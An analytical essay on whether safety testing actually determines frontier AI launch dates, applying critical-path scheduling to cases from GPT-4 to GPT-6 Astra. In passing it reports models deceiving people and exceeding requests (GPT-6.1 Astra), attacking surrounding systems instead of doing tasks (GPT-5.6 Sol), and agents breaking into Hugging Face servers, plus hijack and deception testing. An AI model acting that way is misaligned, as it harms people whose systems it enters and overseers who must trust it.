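# Whether safety work ever sets the launch date of a frontier AI model

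## What it means for safety work to decide a launch date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build these models say they launch one only after it passes a safety review. Some former employees say that managers picked the date first and fitted the review to it. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI until 2024, wrote when he resigned that safety had come second to products. Others doubt both accounts and think that computing capacity, rival companies or governments determine the launch date.

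On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but objected that a private firm should not make the decision. The cancellation is evidence that a review can prevent a launch. It doesn't show how often reviews set the date of launches that go ahead, which is harder to see from outside.

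Safety work covers testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, building safeguards against what the tests find, and deciding whether the result is good enough. The launch date is the first day the general public or ordinary paying customers can use the model. Companies often give selected partners earlier access, and that preview is easily mistaken for the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model before the cancelled one, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to its announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

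### From the end of training to the launch

Training begins with one very long run in which the model learns to predict text. The resulting model is knowledgeable but awkward to use, so engineers put it through post-training, further training that makes it useful and well behaved. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that go well. Along the way, engineers save versions of the model, known as checkpoints. Testers can gain time by starting on an early checkpoint, but customers will then get a version slightly different from the one tested.

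Safety testing examines what a model could do if misused and how it behaves when nobody has asked it for anything bad. For Astra, the main worry was hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a run on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The engineers suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both through previously unknown flaws. To test behaviour, testers placed tempting targets around extremely hard or impossible tasks and watched whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests that simulated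 the benchmark, whereas Astra never did. The contamination problem matters for schedules because one result made another test necessary, and a plan drawn up beforehand might not have left time for it. The testing window, which is the time testers have with a model before its launch, can therefore turn out to be too short even if it looked long enough when it was planned.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. Around the model, it added classifiers (smaller programs that watch for misuse) and monitors that can halt a task. Training a safeguard into the model changes the model being tested, so OpenAI also repeated old attacks to check that earlier fixes still held. Testing and repair therefore repeat, and nobody knows at the start how many rounds they will take.

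Meanwhile, other teams do work that has little to do with safety. Some secure the chips and data centres needed to run the model for customers. Safety work also uses this computing capacity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools for outside customers. Product teams have to fit the model into applications. With Astra, OpenAI updated the software that Codex, its coding assistant, uses to operate a computer, and the makers of Devin, another coding agent, prepared to offer the model in their product on launch day.

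Outside reviewers may also want time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports work with Gray Swan, a firm that tried to hijack the model with malicious instructions. It also has sections on evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Finally, managers choose the launch date. They can wait until every team has finished, or they can announce a date early and ask the teams to meet it. It is hard to tell from outside which they have done. On 1 September, two days before Astra went to its first customers, OpenAI officials told reporters only that a limited group would get it "soon", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026).

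Safety work is less orderly than a list of stages suggests. It can delay a project well before anyone discusses a launch, and it continues afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with protections at each point. Astra had to pass an evaluation of its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) before staff could use it, and then spent a period in restricted use before more of them could use it as a coding agent. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions in the system card because the original evaluation was set up incorrectly.

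### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Developers set out the rules for this in safety frameworks, published policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first such framework appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to write one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. All twelve allow for later revision, and Anthropic has since changed its own.

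Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, called High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must be in place even during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical.

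A framework of this kind requires safeguards to be in place before deployment, but it sets no dates. A company can comply fully whether its review ends the night before launch or a month earlier.

Developers publish a system card with the model, describing tests, risks and safeguards. Astra's card has some seventy pages on topics such as jailbreaks, health advice, deception and monitoring before the assessment under the Preparedness Framework. A card is limited evidence about deployment decisions, which presumably also depend on commercial considerations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes a statement in which OpenAI calls its published safety evaluations "one part" of how it decides on deployment.

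### Four claims that people run together

The claim that safety "comes first" at an AI company can mean any of four things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

The weakest claim is that safety work takes place, and system cards show this, at least for the large developers. But a company could run every test in the Astra card and still launch on the date it had originally planned.

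A stronger claim is that the model must pass before it can launch, which makes the safety work a gate. A gate is compatible with almost any launch date. Airline passengers must clear security, for example, but a passenger who gets through with an hour to spare has no effect on the departure time. Passengers who are delayed sometimes miss their flight, and occasionally the airline holds the plane.

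Another claim is that safety work changes the model, as it did with Astra. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI measured refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor. The company also warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. These changes don't show whether safety work affected Astra's launch date.

Safety work is a binding constraint only if the last claim, that it changes the launch date, is true. A binding constraint is the step that sets the date, so finishing it a day sooner would bring the launch forward. The other three claims don't imply the last one, which can be true even if some of them are false. For example, tests that find no problems but finish late can delay a launch without altering the model. Managers may also delay a launch to wait for a test that no policy requires, so the date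 can move without a formal gate.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks while it strengthened protections. That is more detail about timing than most launch announcements include. But several weeks of extra work on one part of a project can delay the whole project by several weeks or not at all. OpenAI did not give an earlier launch date or say when the product and the capacity were ready, so readers cannot work out how much later customers got access because of the delay.

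Safety work can be valuable even when it isn't binding on the launch date. A safeguard protects people equally well whether engineers finish it two weeks before launch or the night before.

### Critical path and slack

Project planners have had terms for this since the late 1950s. The scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines the critical path in *Best Practice 6* as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule. That sequence determines the earliest date the project can finish.

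The guide uses the example of finishing the inside of a house. Laying the floors takes six working days, fitting the kitchen cabinets takes two, and setting the plumbing fixtures takes three. These tasks must be done in sequence, so the job needs at least eleven days. The laundry room also needs cabinets, which take one day to fit and can be installed while others work on the kitchen. If the fitters start the laundry cabinets a day late, the house is still finished on the same date. Planners call this one day of slack "total float", meaning the time a task can run late without delaying the end of the project. The kitchen cabinets have no float, so a one-day delay in fitting them delays the whole house by a day. If the contract includes laundry cabinets, nobody can move in without them, so they are a gate even though they aren't on the critical path. GAO warns managers that an important activity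 is not necessarily critical, and that some mundane activities are critical.

Applied to an AI model, the idea comes down to two lines:

Launch date = the latest finishing time among all required chains of work

Effect of safety work = the actual launch date − the launch date without the safety work

A chain is a series of tasks in which each must wait for the one before, such as post-training followed by testing. A chain counts as "required" in the first line only if managers would really hold the launch for it, regardless of the policy on the website. If a model never passes, its required chain has no end and the formula gives no launch date, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

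### A launch in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a model's post-training ends on day 40, and safety testing then takes 20 days. The product is ready on day 50, and the data centre will have enough chips on day 75.

Launch = the latest of (40 + 20, 50, 75) = day 75

Testing ends on day 60 and has 15 days of slack. Without it, the launch would still fall on day 75, the latest of 40, 50 and 75, so safety work has no effect on the date. Doubling the number of testers or halving the tests would not make the launch any earlier. The head of testing at this company can truthfully say that no model goes out without the safety team's approval, even though the company was waiting for chips.

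Subtracting the safety work from the schedule assumes that nothing else changes, but teams react to one another's schedules. If the infrastructure team knows that testing never finishes before day 60, it has little reason to pay for chips that would sit idle from day 50. The safety work may then be causing some of the wait for capacity, in which case a measured effect of zero is too low. The measured effect can also be too high. Testers who know that the chips arrive on day 75 may let their work expand to fill the time, and then appear to cause a delay they had nothing to do with.

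Now suppose the testers find a serious fault on day 60, the last day of testing, and it takes 25 days to fix it and test again.

Launch = the latest of (60 + 25, 50, 75) = day 85

The launch moves by only 10 days because the slack in the schedule absorbed the first 15 days of the repair. A company could truthfully say "we spent an extra 25 days on safety," but a reader who took this for a 25-day delay would overestimate the delay by a factor of two and a half. Safety work is now the binding constraint, but only for those 10 days. If engineers shorten the repair by 10 days, the launch returns to day 75. Shortening the repair further would not bring the launch forward, because it would then be waiting for the chips.

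The step that set the launch date therefore changed during the project, from capacity on day 55 to safety on day 65. This is normal, since GAO notes that the critical path shifts as activities run late or finish early. It tells managers to watch "near-critical" activities, which have so little slack that a modest delay would make them determine the launch date. An accurate statement about what is holding up a launch can be out of date a week later.

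When testers happen to find a fault also matters. Suppose they find the same fault on day 50, halfway through, and engineers start repairing it at once while the remaining tests continue. The 25-day repair then ends on day 75, the day the chips arrive.

Launch = the latest of (50 + 25, 50, 75) = day 75

Two chains now end together on day 75, when the chips arrive and the safety repair is finished. Removing either one alone would save no time, while removing both would allow a launch on day 50, when the product is ready. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* allows the path to branch as long as the branches meet at the finish, so planners would call both chains critical. A day's slip in either would delay the launch by a day. Yet neither is a binding constraint in the strict sense, since finishing it sooner gains nothing while the other remains. The two chains jointly account for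 the 25 days between day 50 and day 75, and there is no good way to divide that delay between them. This makes it hard to settle the dispute by asking one team a single question, because a slip in the safety work would have delayed the launch, but dropping that work would not have brought the launch forward.

In all of these versions, the work determines the launch date, but managers can also set the date themselves. In the original plan, with no fault to repair, post-training ends on day 40 and full testing takes 20 days. If the capacity is ready early, by day 50, the formula gives a launch on day 60, with safety work as the binding constraint. But if managers have fixed the launch for day 55, testing gets only 15 of its 20 days.

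On a planner's chart, the testing chain now has slack of minus five days. GAO's *Reasonableness of Float* traces negative slack to a date that somebody has imposed on the schedule, and advises managers to examine and justify that date. Negative slack is easy to misread because scheduling software typically flags every task with zero slack or less as critical. Testing would be flagged as the most critical task in the project, yet the launch would not move if testing ran late. GAO's *Best Practice 7* cautions that under a deadline, low or negative slack may not drive the finish date at all. Testers instead make up the five days in ways the calendar doesn't show: they drop some tests, run more of them in parallel with less time to think about the results, or begin before day 40 on a checkpoint that isn't the final model.

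In this last version, whether safety work affected the date depends on why managers chose day 55. If they chose it months earlier to coincide with a conference, they would have launched that day with or without any testing, so safety work had no effect. But perhaps they wanted to launch on day 50, when everything else was ready, heard that the testers needed until day 60, and split the difference. Then safety work delayed the launch by five days and was also cut short by five days, and the testers who felt rushed and the executives who felt they had waited are both right. The launch day and the testing window are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which one happened.

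## The developers' case: models wait until they are safe enough

AI companies say they launch a model when it is safe enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, said this on 18 May 2024. Silicon Republic reported that Jan Leike had published his reasons for leaving the company the day before. In their reply, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints in full, Altman and Brockman wrote that they were "not sure yet when we'll reach our safety bar for releases" and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* presents this as their response to the charge that OpenAI was rushing products to market.

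They were promising to hold the launch until the safety work was done, however long it took. The promise concerned future systems that would use tools and act on people's behalf, which they expected to need "an enormous amount of foundational work". They also wrote that OpenAI's teams had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely and that the company had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before. They didn't name a launch that had been delayed, so the promise has to be checked against particular launches.

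### Why a delay would be evidence

A company can follow its safety framework without ever changing a launch date, so the developers' argument depends on how much money a company loses by waiting. An unreleased model brings in no money from customers, rivals sign up the people who would have used it, and newer models soon overtake it. A company that cared only about revenue would not accept these losses to follow a rule it wrote itself. If a company does wait, outsiders have some reason to think it takes the rule seriously. A press release is much weaker evidence, because a careless company could publish the same one.

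In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the interviewer told Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a cynic would call the company's talk of a mission marketing, and asked for specific examples. One example he gave was the late release of the first Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

A delayed launch shows that a company prioritizes safety if it meets three conditions. The company must have launched later than it otherwise would have. Safety must have been the reason, which means that the product and the computing capacity were ready or nearly ready. The managers must also have expected the delay to hurt the business. If they expected little harm, large losses afterwards are weak evidence of their priorities.

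It is also somewhat unclear what "safe enough" means. Developers don't claim to wait until the risk is gone. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, and that releasing a system gradually to more people is part of making it safe. Amodei made a similar point at the Council, saying that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* called the launch a "balance" between limiting risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. A balance is more flexible than a fixed standard, because managers weighing risks against benefits can launch with a known problem unsolved and still be following their own policy. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when a launch came too early.

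### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it had "waited over 6 months" to understand the model better, and that later models might need longer. Before the launch, more than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous behaviour, and engineers used the findings to retrain it. By the company's own measurements, the launched version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, to respond to requests for disallowed content.

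That October, OpenAI (2023) described the same six months as time spent "iterating on post-training". This included teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, but engineers also made its answers more factual, taught it to respond conversationally and improved its performance in languages with little training text. A company selling a chatbot would want most of these improvements whatever it thought about risk. Engineers also train models on people's ratings of their answers to make them both more useful and safer, so it is hard to say how much of the six months was spent on safety.

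OpenAI also launched another product during this period. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reproduces a New York Times column by Kevin Roose about the launch. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some of OpenAI's leaders feared that a rival would release one first, and they thought user feedback would help them improve GPT-4. By then, Roose wrote, GPT-4 was "nearly ready" after months of testing and fine-tuning. Three people with knowledge of the company told him it planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023.

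ChatGPT gained more than 30 million users in two months and frequently ran out of processing power, when OpenAI had about 375 employees. Roose did not report that this slowed GPT-4, but it probably took some employees' time. Engineers also trained GPT-4 with the help of ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, which they couldn't have collected before ChatGPT launched on 30 November.

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 well before its official launch. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that its new Bing chatbot had been running on an early version for five weeks (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*). Microsoft let people in from a waiting list, so this was something between a preview and a launch. OpenAI's staff were still trying to break the launch version on 10 March, four days before the official date. Any safety work OpenAI did in those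 last five weeks could have delayed only its own, wider release.

OpenAI also knew of reasons to wait longer. According to the system card, one purpose of the six months was to avoid setting off a race in which companies would lower their safety standards. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch date would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, but OpenAI launched in March. The company had also asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The center found the versions it tried ineffective at this, but it never had the final version. OpenAI launched without waiting for the center to test that version, although it wrote that no one could judge the risk reliably until the center had done so.

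There is good evidence that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, but none that this work, often cited as a delay, changed the launch date. Staff expected the model in early 2023, and it came out then. The safety work may still have determined the date. If the plan already included those six months, no postponement was needed, and the work may have taken longer than the other preparations. OpenAI has not said when it could have launched without the safety work, so the effect on the date is unknown.

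### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT existed but did not launch it until March 2023. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months. He said the technology was so new that Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety properties, and that it was also unsure whether it wanted to start a race.

Other accounts give more weight to competition. The earliest, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), came out days before the launch. It says that the company trained Claude in the spring of 2022, decided to use it for safety research first, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, says that training ended that summer and that Anthropic continued its internal safety testing. In a podcast that NDTV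 covered in 2026, Amodei said the company had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He recalled that once someone else had launched, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and that it could release its own model.

This is better evidence of a delay than the GPT-4 interval. Anthropic never announced an earlier date to compare with the launch, but its managers chose not to release a model they thought they could release. Six months before March 2023 is September 2022, which fits Perrigo's account of a decision that summer.

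Claude's delay is weaker evidence that safety work set the launch date. Anthropic postponed the launch because of a worry about safety, but stopped waiting because a rival released a product. If Anthropic was mainly waiting for another company to start the race, finishing the tests a month sooner would not have brought the launch forward. Claude still came out more than three months after ChatGPT, and safety testing may have filled some of that time.

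Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said in the podcast that it "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Both made these judgements after ChatGPT's success, which few people had foreseen. Some of OpenAI's own employees expected ChatGPT to flop, according to Roose. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring "fame and fortune", so he presumably expected to give up something, but he can't have known in the summer of 2022 that he was giving up billions. The size of the loss therefore shouldn't add much to anyone's estimate of how far Anthropic would go for safety.

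Anthropic also benefited from waiting. Perrigo reported that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. Such a reputation helps attract customers and recruits. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told him that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, a delay can be good business, so delaying does not show that a company would accept a loss for safety. After Anthropic amended its core safety pledge in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

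Khlaaf's criticism doesn't explain 2022 very well. Anthropic was then a startup of about 50 people with no product, it badly needed attention, and a launch would have been the more obvious way to get it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, made a more modest objection. He told Perrigo that the commitments are voluntary and could give way to the profit motive. One costly delay by a young company is little protection against that motive once the company has investors and large rivals.

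### Voice mode and the open-weight model

In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode that let people talk with ChatGPT in near-natural conversation. It planned to start a trial with a small group of paying subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024) quotes the statement in full. OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time.

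So OpenAI changed the date and named capacity among the reasons. The "bar" in this statement is also wider than the "safety bar" in the reply to Leike a month earlier, since access for all paying subscribers, planned for the autumn, would depend on a "safety and reliability bar". OpenAI didn't say which of the tasks would finish last. A small trial doesn't need infrastructure for millions, so capacity probably mattered more for the autumn release, and the trial may have been waiting for better refusals or for a better product. OpenAI said it had moved only the date of the trial, which was a preview.

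The South China Morning Post called the delay a possible setback for OpenAI against a growing field of rivals, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features* (2024) reported that some people had cancelled their subscriptions until the feature arrived. These consequences can show that OpenAI had a serious reason to wait, but not what the reason was, because they would have been the same if the servers had been the only problem.

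The developers have a stronger case in OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025, which anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI first delayed it in June. On 11 July, Altman wrote that the company had planned to launch it the following week but needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported. He did not know how long this would take. He added that once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were out, nobody could pull them back. Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point when he said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

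Fortune (2025) reported the launch on 5 August, between 18 and 22 days after the planned week. Altman did not mention a shortage of computing capacity, which is an unlikely explanation because people can run the model on their own machines. The larger of its two versions fits on one high-end chip. Before the delays of 2026, this was the clearest case of a company moving a launch and giving safety as its only reason.

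OpenAI's later publications show some of what happened in those weeks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model by training it further. They compared it with rival open models, including Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking from China. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks model releases, reports that Kimi K2 came out on 11 July and Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July. Some of the comparisons must have been made during the delay, probably in the last eleven days before launch. But SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped with the biological tests, had finished its analysis before those two models came out. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the attack tests and concluded that the model did not reach the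 High threshold in biology or hacking, even after the extra training.

Still, the case is less informative about frontier models than its dates suggest. Even after the hostile training, the model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already released. It was also free to download, so a few weeks' wait cost the company little direct revenue. And because a release of this kind is irreversible, the company has more reason to be cautious than with a model it can withdraw or repair.

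Willison wondered whether OpenAI had another motive. Chinese companies released a run of strong open models that July, and OpenAI may have been holding its own back until it was notably better than theirs. He offered no evidence, and OpenAI could have had both motives. The Chinese releases also affected the safety decision. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much danger the model would add to what was already available. By that standard, each capable open model a rival released made OpenAI's own easier to approve.

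## The departing staff's case: safety work is fitted to a date already chosen

Altman and Brockman promised to let safety delay releases because Jan Leike had just accused OpenAI of putting products first. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had led Superalignment, a team that studied how people could keep control of AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Both resigned in May 2024, within days of the launch of the model GPT-4o. Leike explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company in recent years. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, until they reached a "breaking point".

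He complained that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes short of computing power, and that its research had become harder to do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*, he wanted OpenAI to devote much more of its capacity to preparing and securing the next generations of models. He ended by asking the remaining employees to "ship" a change of culture.

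Leike's posts are good evidence of what one senior researcher thought of OpenAI's priorities. He didn't say that OpenAI picks a launch date and then fits the safety review to it, though people often quote his "shiny products" line as evidence of that. He named no launch, and no test that managers had cut short. How well a company funds research on future systems doesn't determine whether it finishes testing its current models before launching them. The posts are evidence about launch dates only if a company that puts products first will probably keep the date when a test threatens to delay it.

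### The 20% pledge

Leike's complaint about computing power concerned a public promise. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it said the work would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said the company never delivered it. Leaders set computing budgets every quarter, gave the team far less, and routinely turned down its requests for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and the company then took him back. Another said the team had been short from the start. OpenAI, which had disbanded the team by then, did not respond to Kahn's questions.

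The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule until it disbanded the team after about ten months, but hardly afterwards. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so readers can't check whether OpenAI met the pledge under the 5% reading.

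More chips for Superalignment would probably not have changed any launch date at the time. The team worked on systems that did not yet exist, and nobody has reported that GPT-4o's launch depended on its results. The compute pledge matters more as evidence of how far to trust OpenAI's other promises. The developers' case rests partly on assurances that outsiders can't check, such as the one about release timelines. The compute pledge included a specific figure, and according to six people, OpenAI did not come close to meeting it.

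### One week for GPT-4o

The departing staff can point to an actual launch date, that of GPT-4o. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe*, a July 2024 Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, cites three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet the May launch date that the company's leaders had set. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

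The party is weak evidence of recklessness, because employees expected the model to pass and a company that expects to launch in a given week has to book a room in advance. But the invitations do show that managers must have had a date in mind before the testers had any results.

OpenAI disputed little of this. A representative of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

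The representative revealed more about the date than the critics did. In April, when he saw that time would be tight, he spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed on a "fallback plan" under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming.

Under this plan, a bad result in the final tests would have changed which version customers received, but the launch could still have gone ahead in May. As long as the earlier version was acceptable, finishing the final tests sooner or later would not have moved the launch date. The departing staff have no better evidence for their view, and it comes from a man who was defending the company. The plan was also fairly sensible, because it meant that nobody at OpenAI would have to choose between releasing an alarming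 model and postponing the launch.

The testers could not start until the engineers gave them the final model. They held "dry runs" in the weeks beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities to be ready when it arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Spending more could make up for some of the missing time, because more evaluators can run more tests at once. It was less useful to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reads the results and advises the company's leaders. The preparedness team warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

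Neither side said why OpenAI's leaders chose May or how long the testers would have taken without a deadline. If the leaders had wanted an earlier launch and delayed it to make room for a week of tests, safety work would have affected the date, but nobody has reported this.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that OpenAI hurried either because it was reckless or because its managers thought people exaggerated the dangers of current AI. The second explanation doesn't require bad faith, since managers who expect a model to pass easily have little reason to leave time for a failure. If that explanation is right, GPT-4o is also a poor guide to later models, for which the company itself expected trouble.

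Other former employees thought the rushing was habitual. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, said in a podcast that safety work had repeatedly been "rushed and not very solid" to meet a new product's "shipping date". He had left before GPT-4o's testing week, so he was presumably describing earlier products, though the Post did not specify which. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported more employee complaints about rushed launches and inadequate safety testing, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. A press report in 2025 again described shortened testing, despite Held's promise of more time.

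Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, raised a related worry about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he criticised a company post on safety because he thought it leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If OpenAI did work that way, a short testing window would make a launch more likely, because testers with one week will usually find fewer problems than testers with four.

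### Departures and dismissals in 2026

Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Axios did not give their reasons or quote them on releases, so the list is evidence of little more than turnover. OpenAI had just paused some of its work, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would leave without such pauses. He was an outsider judging other people's motives, but if he is right, the threat of resignations gives staff some influence over the timetable, regardless of the formal review process.

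David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care he thinks it needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. He argued that although the company had "thrived by trial and error", the failures this approach inevitably produces become more serious as models become more capable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and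 layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

Robinson was complaining about the overall pace of launches. This fits the claim that dates come first, because a team that always has another launch ahead is under pressure to finish the current one. It would also fit a company that waited for every test to pass and then hurried into the next project. His essay appeared in the same week that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. Robinson, who had led the company's launch reports, still thought it was moving too fast. The cancellation doesn't contradict his complaint, since a review can stop an unusually bad model and still leave too little time for the ordinary ones.

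An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In Constantin's account, the reply did not deal with the time between launches.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They told the company's safety oversight bodies in a letter that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the letter's two main themes were OpenAI's ability to monitor its most advanced models and its work with outside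 evaluators, neither of which is about when a model should launch.

Their individual accounts were not about launch dates either. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni's account came closest to the dispute over releases. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Those interests could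 include launching on time, but he didn't say so.

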